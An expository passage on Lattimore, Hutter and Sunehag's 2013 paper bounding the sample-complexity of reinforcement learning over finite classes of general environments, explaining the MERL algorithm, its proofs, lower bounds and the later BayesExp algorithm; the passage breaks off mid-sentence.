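# "The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning" (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013)

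## The setting, the measure and what was known before 2013

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act well in an unknown environment by acting and receiving rewards. In *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) asked how many mistakes an agent must make before it acts almost optimally, when its environment may depend on the whole history and may not let it recover from an error. For a finite set of N candidate environments, they gave an algorithm, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL), whose number of mistakes grows in proportion to N, apart from logarithmic factors. They also showed that for some finite sets no algorithm can do much better, and that for some infinite sets no finite bound exists.

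Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag worked at the Australian National University in Canberra. They published the paper in the proceedings of the 30th International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML 2013, PMLR 28(3):28–36), and a longer version dated July 2013 is on arXiv. The paper consists of theorems and proofs, with no experiments.

### Histories, environments and values

An agent and an environment interact in discrete time-steps. At each step the agent chooses one of finitely many actions, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The *history* is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. An *environment* is a rule that determines the probabilities of the next observation and reward from the history and the latest action. A *policy* is a rule that chooses the next action from the history. A learning algorithm is a policy, because whatever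 it has learned is a function of the history.

Most of the theory before 2013 concerned a much narrower kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A learner can therefore estimate how an MDP behaves by counting what follows each action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) describes an algorithm, R-MAX, that records how often it has taken each action in each state, the average reward that followed, and how often each next state followed, as a fraction of the total. With enough visits, these estimates come close to the true values.

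A small example shows where counting fails. Suppose a lock has two keys, L and R, and a display that is always blank. The lock gives a reward of 1 whenever the last three presses were L, R, R, and 0 otherwise. A learner that treats the display as the state sees only one state. If it presses keys at random for a while, it finds that R earns the reward about a quarter of the time and L never does. It then settles on R, but a sequence of only R never earns the reward.

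A learner that knew the length of the code could take the last two presses as the state and so recover an MDP. In a general environment, though, the reward might depend on the first press, or on whether the number of presses so far is prime, so the only safe choice of state is the whole history. The history grows at every step, so no state ever occurs twice and the learner can't form reliable averages from repeated visits. MERL therefore tests whole candidate environments by the reward they predict over a stretch of time, instead of keeping statistics on individual transitions.

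To compare policies, Lattimore and colleagues use discounted reward. Let γ, the discount factor, be a number below 1. The *value* of policy π in environment μ after history $h_t$ is the expected sum of future rewards, each further step weighing less by a factor of γ:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)=\mathbf{E}\left[\,r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\gamma^2 r_{t+3}+\cdots \mid h_t\right].$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 the value lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The best value attainable from the same history is $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t)$.

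Discounting also limits how far ahead an agent has to look. All rewards more than d steps away add at most $\gamma^d/(1-\gamma)$ to the value, and this falls below ε once d is about

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}.$$

This number of steps is the *effective horizon*. With γ = 0.99, values run from 0 to 100, and an agent that ignores everything beyond about 460 steps misjudges a value by at most 1. MERL uses a longer horizon, about 670 steps in this example, to keep the error below ε/8.

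### Counting mistakes

A policy is *ε-optimal* after a history if its value is within ε of the best value attainable from there. Each time-step at which the agent's policy is not ε-optimal counts as one mistake, so the number of mistakes in an infinite run is

$$L=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\left[\,V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)>\varepsilon\,\right],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. The *sample-complexity* of π on a class of environments M is the smallest number Λ such that

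$$P\{L>\Lambda\}<\delta\quad\text{for every environment }\mu\text{ in }M.$$

The bound has to hold in the least favourable environment of the class. An average over the class would not do.

The value in this formula is that of the policy the agent actually follows, including any future exploration. An agent can therefore choose the right action now and still be making a mistake, because its later exploration lowers the policy's value. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Models* (Dyagilev, Mannor and Shimkin, 2008) distinguished this "policy-mistake count" from an "action-mistake count", the number of times the current action would be a mistake even if the agent played optimally afterwards. The paper also proved that the action count never exceeds the policy count, so a bound on policy mistakes covers both.

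The definition does not limit when the mistakes happen or how bad they are, as Strehl and colleagues point out for MDPs. An agent may act well for a million steps and make its last mistake after that, and the definition does not require it to detect that the mistake was its last.

Much of the literature uses a different measure, *regret*, which is the total reward of the best policy minus that of the learner, usually without discounting. Regret is unsuited to environments in which errors are permanent. Suppose the lock is changed so that every later step gives a reward of 1 if the first three presses match the code, but the lock jams and gives 0 from then on if they do not. There are eight possible codes, so an agent with a fixed plan opens only one of the eight locks. On each of the other seven, its regret grows by 1 at every later step, however well it learns. Regret bounds therefore need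 an assumption that mistakes can be undone, which Lattimore and colleagues call ergodicity. The follow-up to the 2013 paper, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014), refers to a connectedness assumption without which regret bounds are meaningless.

Sample-complexity avoids the difficulty because it compares the agent's value with the best value still achievable. Once the lock has jammed, every policy has value 0 and is therefore optimal, so the agent makes no further mistakes and has made at most three. This allows finite bounds without assuming that the agent can recover, but the bounds are weaker than they may sound, because a jam counts as at most three mistakes however much reward it destroys. Discounting keeps values finite and lets an agent judge a candidate environment after d steps instead of waiting forever.

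The guarantee depends on the substantial assumption that the true environment is in M. If M consists of the eight three-press locks and the real lock has a four-press code, the theorem gives no guarantee. A larger class is more likely to contain the true environment, but the bound grows with the class size N. The question of how large the class can become before all guarantees fail comes from earlier work on ideal agents.

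### AIXI and the study of ideal agents

Marcus Hutter, the second author, had taken the class to an extreme. Hutter's agent AIXI, set out at length in a book of 2005, considers every computable environment at once. Leike (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, gives the definition in compact form. Each environment ν receives a weight $w(\nu)=2^{-K(\nu)}$, where K(ν) is the length of its shortest description, so that simple environments weigh more. The weighted sum

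$$\xi=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\nu$$

is a single mixed environment, and AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ. No computer can run it, since no program can find the shortest description of everything.

AIXI and the research programme around it are meant to set a standard for rational behaviour. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, adopt Hutter's view that an intelligent agent is one that can act well in a wide range of environments. AIXI is designed to maximise expected reward under its own weights on the environments in its class, but in some of those environments it explores too little to end up acting optimally.

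The research programme asks what an agent can learn from data, leaving computation aside. In the doctoral thesis *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, Lattimore explains that building a universal agent is so hard that the thesis separates efficiency with data from efficiency with computation and studies only the first, at times with agents that provably cannot be computed. One of the questions Lattimore asks is "what is the largest class of environments for which learning is possible?" The 2013 paper takes its definition of an environment from Hutter's book and also studies only efficiency with data. Its bound on MERL's mistakes therefore does not guarantee that a machine could choose MERL's actions in reasonable time.

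### Finite bounds before 2013

The measure came from work on MDPs. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much data an agent must collect in order to learn, and gave answers for several kinds of access to the environment. With a simulator, the agent can sample any state. In the hardest case, it has one unbroken chain of experience, with no simulator and no return to a starting state. For that case, Kakade asked at how many states the agent is exploring instead of exploiting what it knows. Strehl and colleagues credit Kakade with the formal definition of the measure, which is the number of time-steps at which the current policy falls more than ε short of the optimal value. They collected the best bounds known by 2009. For R-MAX, the number of these time-steps grows with the square of the number of states, because the algorithm has to estimate a probability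 for each pair of states under each action.

Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, reduced the dependence on the horizon to the cube of 1/(1−γ), with a lower bound that matches up to logarithms. The improvement comes from replacing the usual Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which takes variance into account. In a two-state example, an error of x in an estimated transition probability shifts the estimated value by about $x/(1-\gamma)^2$, so the learner needs the probability to within $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2$. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about $1/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ visits. The shift in value is this large only when the probability of staying in the same state is above γ. The variance is then below 1−γ, so Bernstein's inequality removes one factor of 1/(1−γ). The proof assumes that each action leads to at most two possible next states.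 Without that assumption, their bound again grows with the square of the number of states.

All these bounds grow with the number of states, so they give no useful guarantee when every history is a new state. Other work had begun to use the number of candidate environments instead of the number of states. Dyagilev and colleagues considered a finite set of MDPs that share their states and actions and differ in a parameter. Their example is a queue with room for 100 customers. It has 100 states, but its probabilities depend only on the arrival rate and the service rate. Their algorithm keeps a list of plausible parameters. At each step it picks the parameter with the highest value from the current state and takes the best action under that parameter. It removes a parameter from the list when another makes the observed history more likely by a set factor. The number of mistakes is linear in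 the number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend on the number of states.

Diuk, Li and Leffler (2009), in *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning*, studied prediction. A learner hears k forecasters, each giving a probability of rain, and one of them always gives the right probability. The learner must either predict accurately or admit that it does not know, and it sees the weather only after such an admission. The days may differ in arbitrary ways and need never repeat, so the learner cannot rely on counting outcomes over repeated days, just as it cannot with histories. Instead, it compares forecasters in pairs. On days when two of them clearly disagree, it adds up the squared error of each, and after enough such days it discards the worse one. Diuk, Li and Leffler proved that the number of admissions is of order $(k/\varepsilon^2)\ln(k/\delta)$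 and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They used the method to discover which variables influence which in MDPs whose state consists of many variables. As Lattimore and Hutter noted in 2014, the forecasting problem corresponds to γ = 0, where only the next step matters. The learner never has to plan how to reach a situation in which the candidates disagree.

Sunehag and Hutter came closest to the general problem by allowing environments that can depend on the whole history. For a finite set of deterministic environments, their agent picks the candidate with the highest achievable reward and follows the best policy for it until an observation contradicts it. Until then, the agent receives the reward expected under that candidate, which is at least as much as it could get in the true environment. The agent can therefore make a mistake only within one horizon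 before a contradiction. Each contradiction removes a candidate, so with N candidates the total number of mistakes is at most N times the horizon. For eight locks that allow repeated attempts, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this bound is about 3,700 steps.

This argument fails in stochastic environments, because a false candidate may give every observed event some probability and so never be contradicted. Sunehag and Hutter instead discard a candidate when its likelihood falls too far below that of the best one. They prove that, with a probability set by this threshold, the agent is ε-optimal from some time onwards, but they do not say how many steps that takes. In 2013, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag set out to find that number.

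The table shows how each bound grows, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of candidates.

| Work | Environments | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Strehl and colleagues, for R-MAX | Finite MDPs | S²A / (ε³(1−γ)⁶) |
| Lattimore and Hutter, 2012 | Finite MDPs, two next states per action | SA / (ε²(1−γ)³) |
| Dyagilev and colleagues | N finite MDPs | N / (ε³(1−γ)⁶) |
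| Diuk and colleagues | N forecasters, one step ahead | N / ε² |
| Sunehag and Hutter | N deterministic environments | N / (1−γ) |
| Lattimore and colleagues | N arbitrary environments | N / (ε²(1−γ)³) |

Lattimore and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier work on sample-complexity for completely general environments, and that the forecasting problem was perhaps the most closely related. They did not cite a 2008 paper by Dyagilev, Mannor and Shimkin, which the 2014 follow-up by Lattimore and Hutter lists beside the 2013 paper as earlier work on the finite-set problem. The 2008 theorem covers only MDPs with finitely many states, so the 2013 claim to novelty still holds for environments that depend on their history, but the 2008 paper already had a bound linear in the number of candidates. The 2013 paper also improved the rate. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, its expression in the table is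 smaller than the 2008 one by a factor of a million.

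## A finite set of arbitrary environments and the MERL algorithm

If the environment is stochastic, observations may never contradict a false candidate, so an algorithm has to seek out situations where the candidates differ and decide when the evidence against one is strong enough to reject it. MERL does both using the discounted return over a fixed number of steps. Its inputs are the N candidate environments, the accuracy ε and the permitted probability of failure δ.

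### The algorithm

MERL keeps a list of the candidates that it has not yet removed. Before each decision it takes the optimal policy of every candidate on the list and works out how much that policy would earn in every candidate over the next

$$d=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{8}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$$

steps. With ten candidates, this makes 100 predicted values. MERL then proceeds as follows.

1. It finds the policy π for which the highest and lowest predictions lie furthest apart. Call the candidate with the highest prediction the upper candidate, $\overline\nu$, and the one with the lowest the lower candidate, $\underline\nu$. The gap between their predictions is Δ.
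2. If Δ is at most ε/4, MERL exploits. It takes one step of the optimal policy for the first candidate on the list and returns to step 1.
3. If Δ is greater than ε/4, MERL explores. It follows π for d steps and adds up the discounted return R.
4. After exploring, it compares R with both predictions:

$$X(\overline\nu)=(1-\gamma)\left(V^{\pi}_{\overline\nu}-R\right),\qquad X(\underline\nu)=(1-\gamma)\left(R-V^{\pi}_{\underline\nu}\right).$$

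5. It removes a candidate whose X values have added up to too much, and returns to step 1.

X is positive for the upper candidate when the return is below its prediction, and for the lower candidate when the return is above its prediction. The factor 1−γ keeps X between −1 and 1.

MERL keeps separate sums for gaps of different sizes. Group κ holds the exploration phases whose gap lies between $\varepsilon_\kappa=2^{\kappa-2}\varepsilon$ and twice that amount, so the groups run from ε/4 up to the largest possible gap, 1/(1−γ). Let |K| be the number of groups, and let E be the number of phases in one group in which a candidate was the upper or lower one. MERL removes the candidate if

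$$\sum_{i=1}^{E}X_i\;\ge\;\sqrt{2E\log\frac{E}{\delta_1}},\qquad \delta_1=\frac{\delta}{32\,|K|\,N^{3/2}}.$$

It runs this test only when E reaches a power of $\alpha=4\sqrt N/(4\sqrt N-1)$, rounded up. E grows by about 21% between tests for two candidates, and by about 9% for ten.

### Why MERL tests returns

MERL can test returns even though no history occurs twice, because every candidate predicts an expected return after every history. If the true environment is the upper or lower candidate, its X has an expected value of zero after any history, so MERL can add up X values from different histories. As long as the true environment is on the list, the true value of π lies between the two predictions, so neither candidate's X has a negative expected value. Since the predictions are more than ε/4 apart, at least one of them is wrong by more than ε/8.

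Other tests also work without repeated states. Diuk and colleagues compared one-step forecasts, and Dyagilev and colleagues compared likelihoods. An advantage of testing returns is that they measure only what matters for choosing a policy. If a candidate is wrong about the colours on a display but right about all returns, MERL may keep it forever without harm. But MERL also wastes evidence. Even if the display shows a colour that is impossible in one candidate, MERL keeps that candidate until its predicted returns turn out to be wrong. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged this weakness in 2014.

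### An example with two buttons

Let γ = 0.9, so that values run from 0 to 10, and let ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. A machine has two buttons. Button B always gives a reward of 0.4, so pressing it forever has a value of 4. Button A gives a reward of 1 with some probability and otherwise 0. This probability is 0.6 in the true environment and 0.2 in a false candidate, so pressing A forever has a value of 6 in the true environment and 2 in the false one. (Stopping the sum after d steps lowers these values by about 1%, which the figures below ignore.)

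The horizon d is 10 log 80, or about 44 steps. The candidates agree about B and differ by 4 about A, so MERL presses A for 44 steps and compares the return with 6 and 2. The true environment's X is 0.1(6 − R), which is 0 on average. The false candidate's X is 0.1(R − 2), which is 0.4 on average. With six groups of gap sizes, δ₁ is about 0.00009, and the false candidate's sum reaches the threshold when

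$$0.4\,E\;\ge\;\sqrt{2E\log(E/\delta_1)}.$$

The two sides both reach about 72 after about 180 phases. MERL tests after 158 phases and next after 191, so it typically removes the false candidate after 191 phases, or about 8,400 steps. With one candidate left, the gap is always zero, so MERL exploits from then on.

A person watching the machine could usually tell the two probabilities apart after a single phase, far sooner than MERL, because in 44 presses A gives about 26 rewards if the probability is 0.6 and about 9 if it is 0.2. MERL needs more phases because it makes no assumption about how the rewards within a phase depend on one another. In an arbitrary environment, one hidden coin toss at the start of a phase might decide all 44 rewards, and the phase would then give no more information than the toss. The threshold allows for such environments, so MERL uses more phases than necessary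 in easier ones.

Exploration steps are only sometimes mistakes. Here A is the better button, so MERL makes no mistakes during its 8,400 steps of exploration. If the candidate with probability 0.2 were the true one, exploration would take about as long, but nearly all of those steps would be mistakes because A would be worth 2 and B 4. The proof of MERL's bound counts every exploration step as a mistake in both cases.

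Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, object to phases of pure exploration. Suppose one option returns between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that always investigates the most uncertain option takes the first, although nothing it learns there could change which is better. MERL avoids this error because it considers only policies that are optimal for some candidate environment. But its exploration can still lose more value than necessary. Suppose policies P and Q have values 6 and 5 in one candidate, and 2 and 8 in another. The value of P differs by 4 between the candidates and that of Q by 3, so MERL explores with P and loses 6 if the second candidate is true. An optimistic agent, which Sunehag and Hutter favour, would try Q because its value might be 8. It would also learn which candidate was right, and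 would lose at most 1.

MERL also does not avoid danger. If a policy earns the maximum reward forever in one candidate environment, but permanently jams a lock and earns nothing in another, the gap between its values in the two is the largest possible, so MERL tries that policy first.

### Theorem 1

For every true environment among the N candidates, Lattimore and colleagues proved that the number of mistakes L satisfies

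$$P\{L\ge d\,(E_{\max}+G_{\max})\}\le\delta,$$

where

$$E_{\max}=\frac{2^{16}N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log^2\frac{2^{9}N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2\delta_1},\qquad G_{\max}=|K|\,E_{\max}.$$

E_max limits the number of exploration phases. G_max limits the number of "failure phases", in which MERL is exploiting but its policy still falls more than ε short. Without lower-order logarithmic factors, the bound is of order

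$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\log^2\frac{N}{\delta\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}.$$

Each phase lasts about 1/(1−γ) steps, which accounts for one factor of 1/(1−γ). The other two factors and the 1/ε² come from the number of samples needed to detect an error, which grows with the inverse square of the error's size relative to the range of returns. Returns range from 0 to 1/(1−γ), so an error of ε has relative size ε(1−γ). Halving ε therefore multiplies the bound by about 4, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 1,000. The bound does not depend on the numbers of states, observations or actions.

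The factor N arises because MERL may have to rule out each false candidate separately. In a class with more structure, the same data can rule out many candidates at once. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (Henaff, 2019) describes a similar algorithm for MDPs with fixed-length episodes. Like MERL, the algorithm looks for the policy on which two remaining models disagree most, but it compares their predictions of states instead of returns and uses each batch of episodes to test every remaining model. The number of episodes grows only logarithmically with the number of models, and with the square of the rank of a matrix that lists each model's error under each policy. In a finite MDP, this rank is at most the number of states. Arbitrary environments need not have such structure, so evidence against one candidate may have no bearing on the others.

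### Why the true environment survives and exploration ends

The proof first shows that MERL is unlikely to remove the true environment. The running sum of the true environment's X values is a martingale, meaning its expected next change is zero whatever has happened so far. By Azuma's inequality, if no change exceeds 1 in size, the sum after E changes reaches λ with probability at most $\exp(-\lambda^2/2E)$. For MERL's threshold, this bound equals δ₁/E.

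MERL tests only at counts that grow geometrically, so these probabilities add up to less than $4\sqrt N\,\delta_1$. If it tested at every count, they would add up to δ₁(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. Lattimore and colleagues sum the $4\sqrt N\,\delta_1$ bound over all groups of gap sizes and conclude that the true environment survives every test with probability at least 1 − δ/4.

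The number of exploration phases is harder to bound, because MERL cannot determine which of the two candidates in a phase was wrong. If it could, it would eliminate each false candidate after about 1/(ε²(1−γ)²) phases, up to logarithmic factors, and the bound would follow. Instead, a false candidate may be one of the two in many phases where its prediction is right. Those phases raise its threshold without raising its expected sum.

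Call a phase in group κ *effective* for a candidate if the candidate's prediction is wrong by more than $\varepsilon_\kappa/2$. Suppose a candidate has appeared in E phases of the group and F of them were effective. Its expected sum grows in proportion to F, while the threshold grows roughly like √E, so elimination depends on the size of F²/E. An averaging argument, Lemma 8 in the paper, shows that this is large enough for at least one candidate. Let y be a candidate's share of all appearances in the group, and let x = F/E be the effective fraction of its own appearances. Every phase is effective for at least one of its two candidates, so the sum of xy over all candidates is at least 1/2. Since x(1−x) is never more than 1/4,

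$$\sum x^2y=\sum xy-\sum x(1-x)\,y\;\ge\;\tfrac12-\tfrac14=\tfrac14 .$$

At least one of the N terms is therefore 1/(4N) or more. For example, if ten candidates share 1,000 appearances evenly, each has 100 appearances, of which 50 are effective. Then x²y = 0.25 × 0.1 = 1/40, which is exactly the guaranteed minimum.

The quantity x²y equals F²/E divided by the total number of appearances. Once that total is of order $N/(\varepsilon_\kappa^2(1-\gamma)^2)$, up to logarithmic factors, this candidate's expected sum is at least twice its threshold. The candidate can then remain only after an unlikely sequence of returns, and Azuma's inequality bounds the probability of that as well.

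This step also explains the unusual value of α. UCRL2, an earlier algorithm for MDPs, updates its estimates whenever a count doubles, which would be too infrequent for MERL. The effective phases may make up as little as $1/(2\sqrt N)$ of the candidate's appearances, and with doubling they might all come after the last test. With MERL's α, at most about $1/(4\sqrt N)$ of the appearances come after the last test, so at least half of the effective phases come before it.

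This step also produces a squared logarithm in Theorem 1. The threshold rises with the number of phases, so the required total T appears on both sides of the condition T ≥ a log(bT), with $a=2^9N/(\varepsilon_\kappa^2(1-\gamma)^2)$ and b = 1/δ₁. By Lemma 9 in the paper, T = 4a log²(ab) satisfies this condition. The smaller value 2a log(ab) does too, because 2 log y is less than y for every positive y. The learning problem therefore does not require the square at this step, which comes from a convenient choice in the lemma.

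### Exploitation and failure phases

When MERL exploits, the value of any policy that is optimal for one of the remaining candidates differs by at most ε/4 between any two of them. Suppose MERL follows the optimal policy of candidate ν while the true environment μ is also among the remaining candidates. The value of μ's optimal policy is at most ε/4 lower in ν than in μ. In ν, MERL's policy is at least as good as μ's optimal policy, and its value in μ is at most ε/4 lower than in ν. Ignoring rewards beyond d steps adds ε/8 to the possible loss, so MERL's policy is within 5ε/8 of optimal in μ (Lemma 5).

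This does not complete the proof, because sample-complexity depends on the value lost in later exploration as well as on the current action. MERL follows ν's optimal policy only until its next exploration phase. When a phase that would lose much value is likely to begin soon, the value of MERL's policy may therefore be more than ε below optimal.

A failure phase is a period of d steps that starts at such a moment. It is used only in the proof, since MERL cannot detect it. At most 5ε/8 of the shortfall comes from the exploiting policy, so at least 3ε/8 must come from future exploration. Rewards too distant to matter account for at most ε/4 of that, and an exploration phase in group κ reduces the value by at most $4\varepsilon_\kappa$. So for at least one group, an exploration phase begins within d steps with probability at least $2^{-\kappa-3}/|K|$. With six groups, this bound is about 2%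 for the smallest gaps and less than 0.1% for the largest.

In every failure phase, exploration thus begins with at least a certain probability. The number of exploration phases is limited, so there cannot be many failure phases. With high probability, the number of failure phases in group κ is at most $2^{\kappa+4}|K|$ times the bound on the number of exploration phases.

Grouping by size keeps this total small. From one group to the next, as the gaps grow, the bound on exploration phases falls by a factor of 4, because MERL detects larger errors sooner, while the number of failure phases per exploration phase doubles. The product therefore halves each time, and the sum over all groups stays close to the product for the smallest gaps. Without groups, the proof would have to multiply the largest bound on exploration phases by the largest number of failure phases per exploration phase, which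 would make the final bound larger by a factor of about 1/(ε(1−γ)).

### The size of the guarantee and the cost of planning

With ten candidates and the same γ, ε and δ as in the example, E_max is about 4 × 10¹⁰ phases and G_max is six times as large. Their sum, multiplied by 44 steps per phase, gives a bound of about 1.2 × 10¹³ mistakes. An agent that acted a million times a second would take almost five months to make that many. For ten deterministic environments, Sunehag and Hutter's 2012 argument gives a bound of about 230 mistakes. The constants in the MERL proof are larger than those in the theorem. Summing the proof's bounds on failure phases over the groups gives a factor of about 2²⁰ where G_max has 2¹⁶, which raises the bound for MERL to about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ mistakes.

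The expression N/(ε²(1−γ)³) is 10,000 here, and constants and logarithms multiply it by a billion or more. The theorem is therefore informative about how the number of mistakes grows with N, ε and γ, but not very informative about how many MERL would make in practice. For the two-button machine, the theorem's formula gives 1.7 × 10¹² steps, about 200 million times the 8,400 steps that MERL typically needs to remove the false candidate. MERL does not use E_max or G_max when it runs, so looser constants in the proof do not slow it down.

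Computation is a separate obstacle. Lattimore and colleagues note that MERL's running time can be arbitrarily large, because the difficulty of finding the policy with the largest gap depends on the class of environments. Even if a computer could look up the probabilities of the next observation and reward in constant time, computing the value of an optimal policy would take time exponential in the horizon. With two actions and two possible responses to each, there are 4⁴⁴, or about 3 × 10²⁶, possible continuations over 44 steps.

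Henaff also assumes exact planning in the theoretical analysis and accepts that the resulting algorithm is infeasible for many problems. For the experiments, Henaff replaced the full set of models with four to eight neural networks. That version can fail if all the networks make the same wrong prediction about an unexplored region with high rewards, because the algorithm uses disagreement between the networks to decide where to explore.

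## How tight the bound is: hard finite sets, Markov decision processes and compact classes

MERL's bound grows in proportion to N, the number of candidate environments. No learner can do much better on some classes, but N greatly overstates the difficulty of others. For an infinite class, the bound needs some finite number in place of N.

### Four states and N actions

Lattimore and colleagues base their lower bound on N small MDPs with the same four states and N actions. The agent stays in a waiting state for about 1/(1−γ) steps whatever it does, and then moves to a choice state. Its action there takes it either to a good state, with a reward of 1 at every step, or to a bad state, with a reward of 0. The agent stays in the good or bad state for about 1/(1−γ) steps before the cycle starts again. Most actions lead to the good state with probability 1/2, but in environment k, the probability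 for action k is slightly higher, by an amount of order ε(1−γ).

The agent can find the better action only by trial. The values of the good and bad states differ by an amount of order 1/(1−γ), so an advantage of order ε(1−γ) in probability raises the value by about ε. Detecting a bias of size x in a coin takes about 1/x² tosses, so detecting this advantage takes about 1/(ε²(1−γ)²) trials. The agent learns almost nothing about one action by trying another, so it needs about N times as many trials in total. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved a bound of this kind in 2004 for bandits, which are problems with a single state where each action gives a random reward.

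The waiting state adds another factor of 1/(1−γ). If the policy would choose badly on reaching the choice state, its value is already too low during the wait, so one bad choice produces about 1/(1−γ) mistakes. Every learner therefore makes, in at least one of the N environments and up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

mistakes with probability at least δ.

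The last step needs care because a policy may plan good actions for some arrival times and bad actions for others. Lattimore and Hutter handled this in a 2012 proof for a similar class by weighting each planned action by the discounted probability that the agent will take it. If bad actions have at least half of the total weight when a wait begins, they still have at least a quarter of it throughout the next 1/(16(1−γ)) steps, which is enough to keep the policy's value more than ε below the optimum. In that proof the better action's advantage is 16ε(1−γ). The 2013 paper uses ε(1−γ), which is too small for a bad choice to lose more than ε, but correcting this changes only the constant.

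The bound in Theorem 1 is therefore nearly the best possible for this class. The difficulty comes from having N actions to test, where N happens to be the number of environments as well. Dependence on the history plays no part, since the environments are ordinary MDPs.

### A better action that changes over time

The lower bound contains log(1/δ), whereas MERL's upper bound contains the square of log(N/(δε(1−γ))). In 2014, Lattimore and Hutter worked on both the upper and lower bounds to address this gap.

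Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag first explain why classes of bandit-like environments that stay the same over time cannot produce a factor of log N. Median elimination, an existing method, tests every action moderately often, discards the worse half and tests the survivors more thoroughly. Only a few actions receive the most thorough tests, so the total number of tests stays of order N.

Their new class has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The uncertain action gives 1 or 0, with a probability slightly above or slightly below 1/2. The better action changes once, at an unknown multiple of L steps, where L is large. Suppose the safe action is better before the change. At the start of each period of L steps, the agent has to try the uncertain action to find out whether the change has happened, and before the change every trial is a mistake. It cannot postpone the decision,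 because waiting might cost L mistakes. Lattimore and Hutter argue that the agent must be right in all N periods, so it can allow an error probability of only δ/N in each. That takes about log(N/δ)/ε² trials per period. With long-lasting rewards and a waiting period added, as in the four-state class, the bound becomes

$$c\,\frac{\log(1/2)}{\log\gamma}\,\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{N}{\delta},$$

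where c is a constant and the first fraction is the number of steps after which the discount has halved a reward, about 0.7/(1−γ).

This argument leaves the factor log N in doubt. In any one environment the change happens only once, so the agent only needs to keep the probability of missing it below δ. Suppose it tries the uncertain action in each period until the rewards are 1/δ times as likely without a change as with one. It then misses the change with probability at most δ, after only about log(1/δ)/ε² trials per period. The published formula also makes the uncertain action better before the change instead of after it. An agent could then take that action without loss until its rewards fell, and even the factor N would disappear. The theorem asserts only that some class has the stated bound, and the complete proof is in a technical report. For small N, replacing log(N/δ) with log(1/δ)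 makes little difference: with N = 10 and δ = 0.05, the first is 5.3 and the second is 3.0.

If the theorem holds, the lower bound and the best upper bound differ by a single factor of log(1/(ε(1−γ))). This factor arises because the upper bound includes the whole effective horizon, while the lower bound includes only the steps until the discount has halved.

### BayesExp

BayesExp is the algorithm with that upper bound. It combines the N candidates into a weighted mixture, as AIXI does with all computable environments. All weights start at 1/N, and a candidate gains weight when it predicts the history better than the others. BayesExp uses the total variation distance to measure how far a candidate's predictions are from the mixture's. This distance is half the sum, over all possible continuations, of the absolute difference between their two probabilities. It is 0 when the predictions are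 identical and 1 when they have no possible outcome in common.

1. BayesExp considers the optimal policy of each remaining candidate and the optimal policy for the mixture. It finds the policy and the candidate for which the distance from the mixture over the next d steps is largest.
2. If this distance is greater than ε(1−γ)/4, BayesExp explores by following that policy for d steps.
3. Otherwise it takes one step of the optimal policy for the mixture.
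4. In both cases it adds each candidate's squared distance to a running total, and it removes candidates whose total exceeds log(4N/δ²).

The true environment is likely to survive because the mixture soon learns to predict it well. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the sum of its squared distances never exceeds the limit. Each exploration phase adds at least ε²(1−γ)²/16 to some candidate's total, so there can be only about

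$$\frac{16N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{4N}{\delta^2}$$

such phases, whatever the agent observes. This replaces the averaging argument that the proof for MERL needed.

Theorem 4 of the 2014 paper bounds the total number of mistakes. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

$$\frac{416\,N\,d}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{4N}{\delta^2},\qquad d=\frac{\log(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/12)}{\log\gamma}.$$

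Exploration accounts for 16 of the 416 and failure phases for the other 400. For N = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1.8 × 10⁸ steps, compared with 1.2 × 10¹³ for MERL.

Lattimore and Hutter attribute MERL's weaker performance to its design. Besides ignoring observations, it compares only two environments in each exploration phase and tests for removal only at widely spaced counts, so they argue that it cannot benefit when a problem is easy. This is slightly too harsh, since MERL detects large gaps sooner than small ones, but it is still much slower than BayesExp on the two-button machine. MERL takes 191 phases to remove the false candidate there, while BayesExp takes about nine, or just over 400 steps. After one phase, BayesExp's mixture puts almost all its weight on the true environment, so each further phase adds nearly 1 to the false candidate's total, and the limit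 for removal is about 8.

For bandits, Lattimore and Hutter proved that BayesExp adapts in this way. Take γ = 0 and N actions that each give a reward of 1 or 0. In environment k, action k succeeds with probability 1/2 and every other action with probability 1/2 − Δₖ, where Δₖ is at least ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes is at most the sum of

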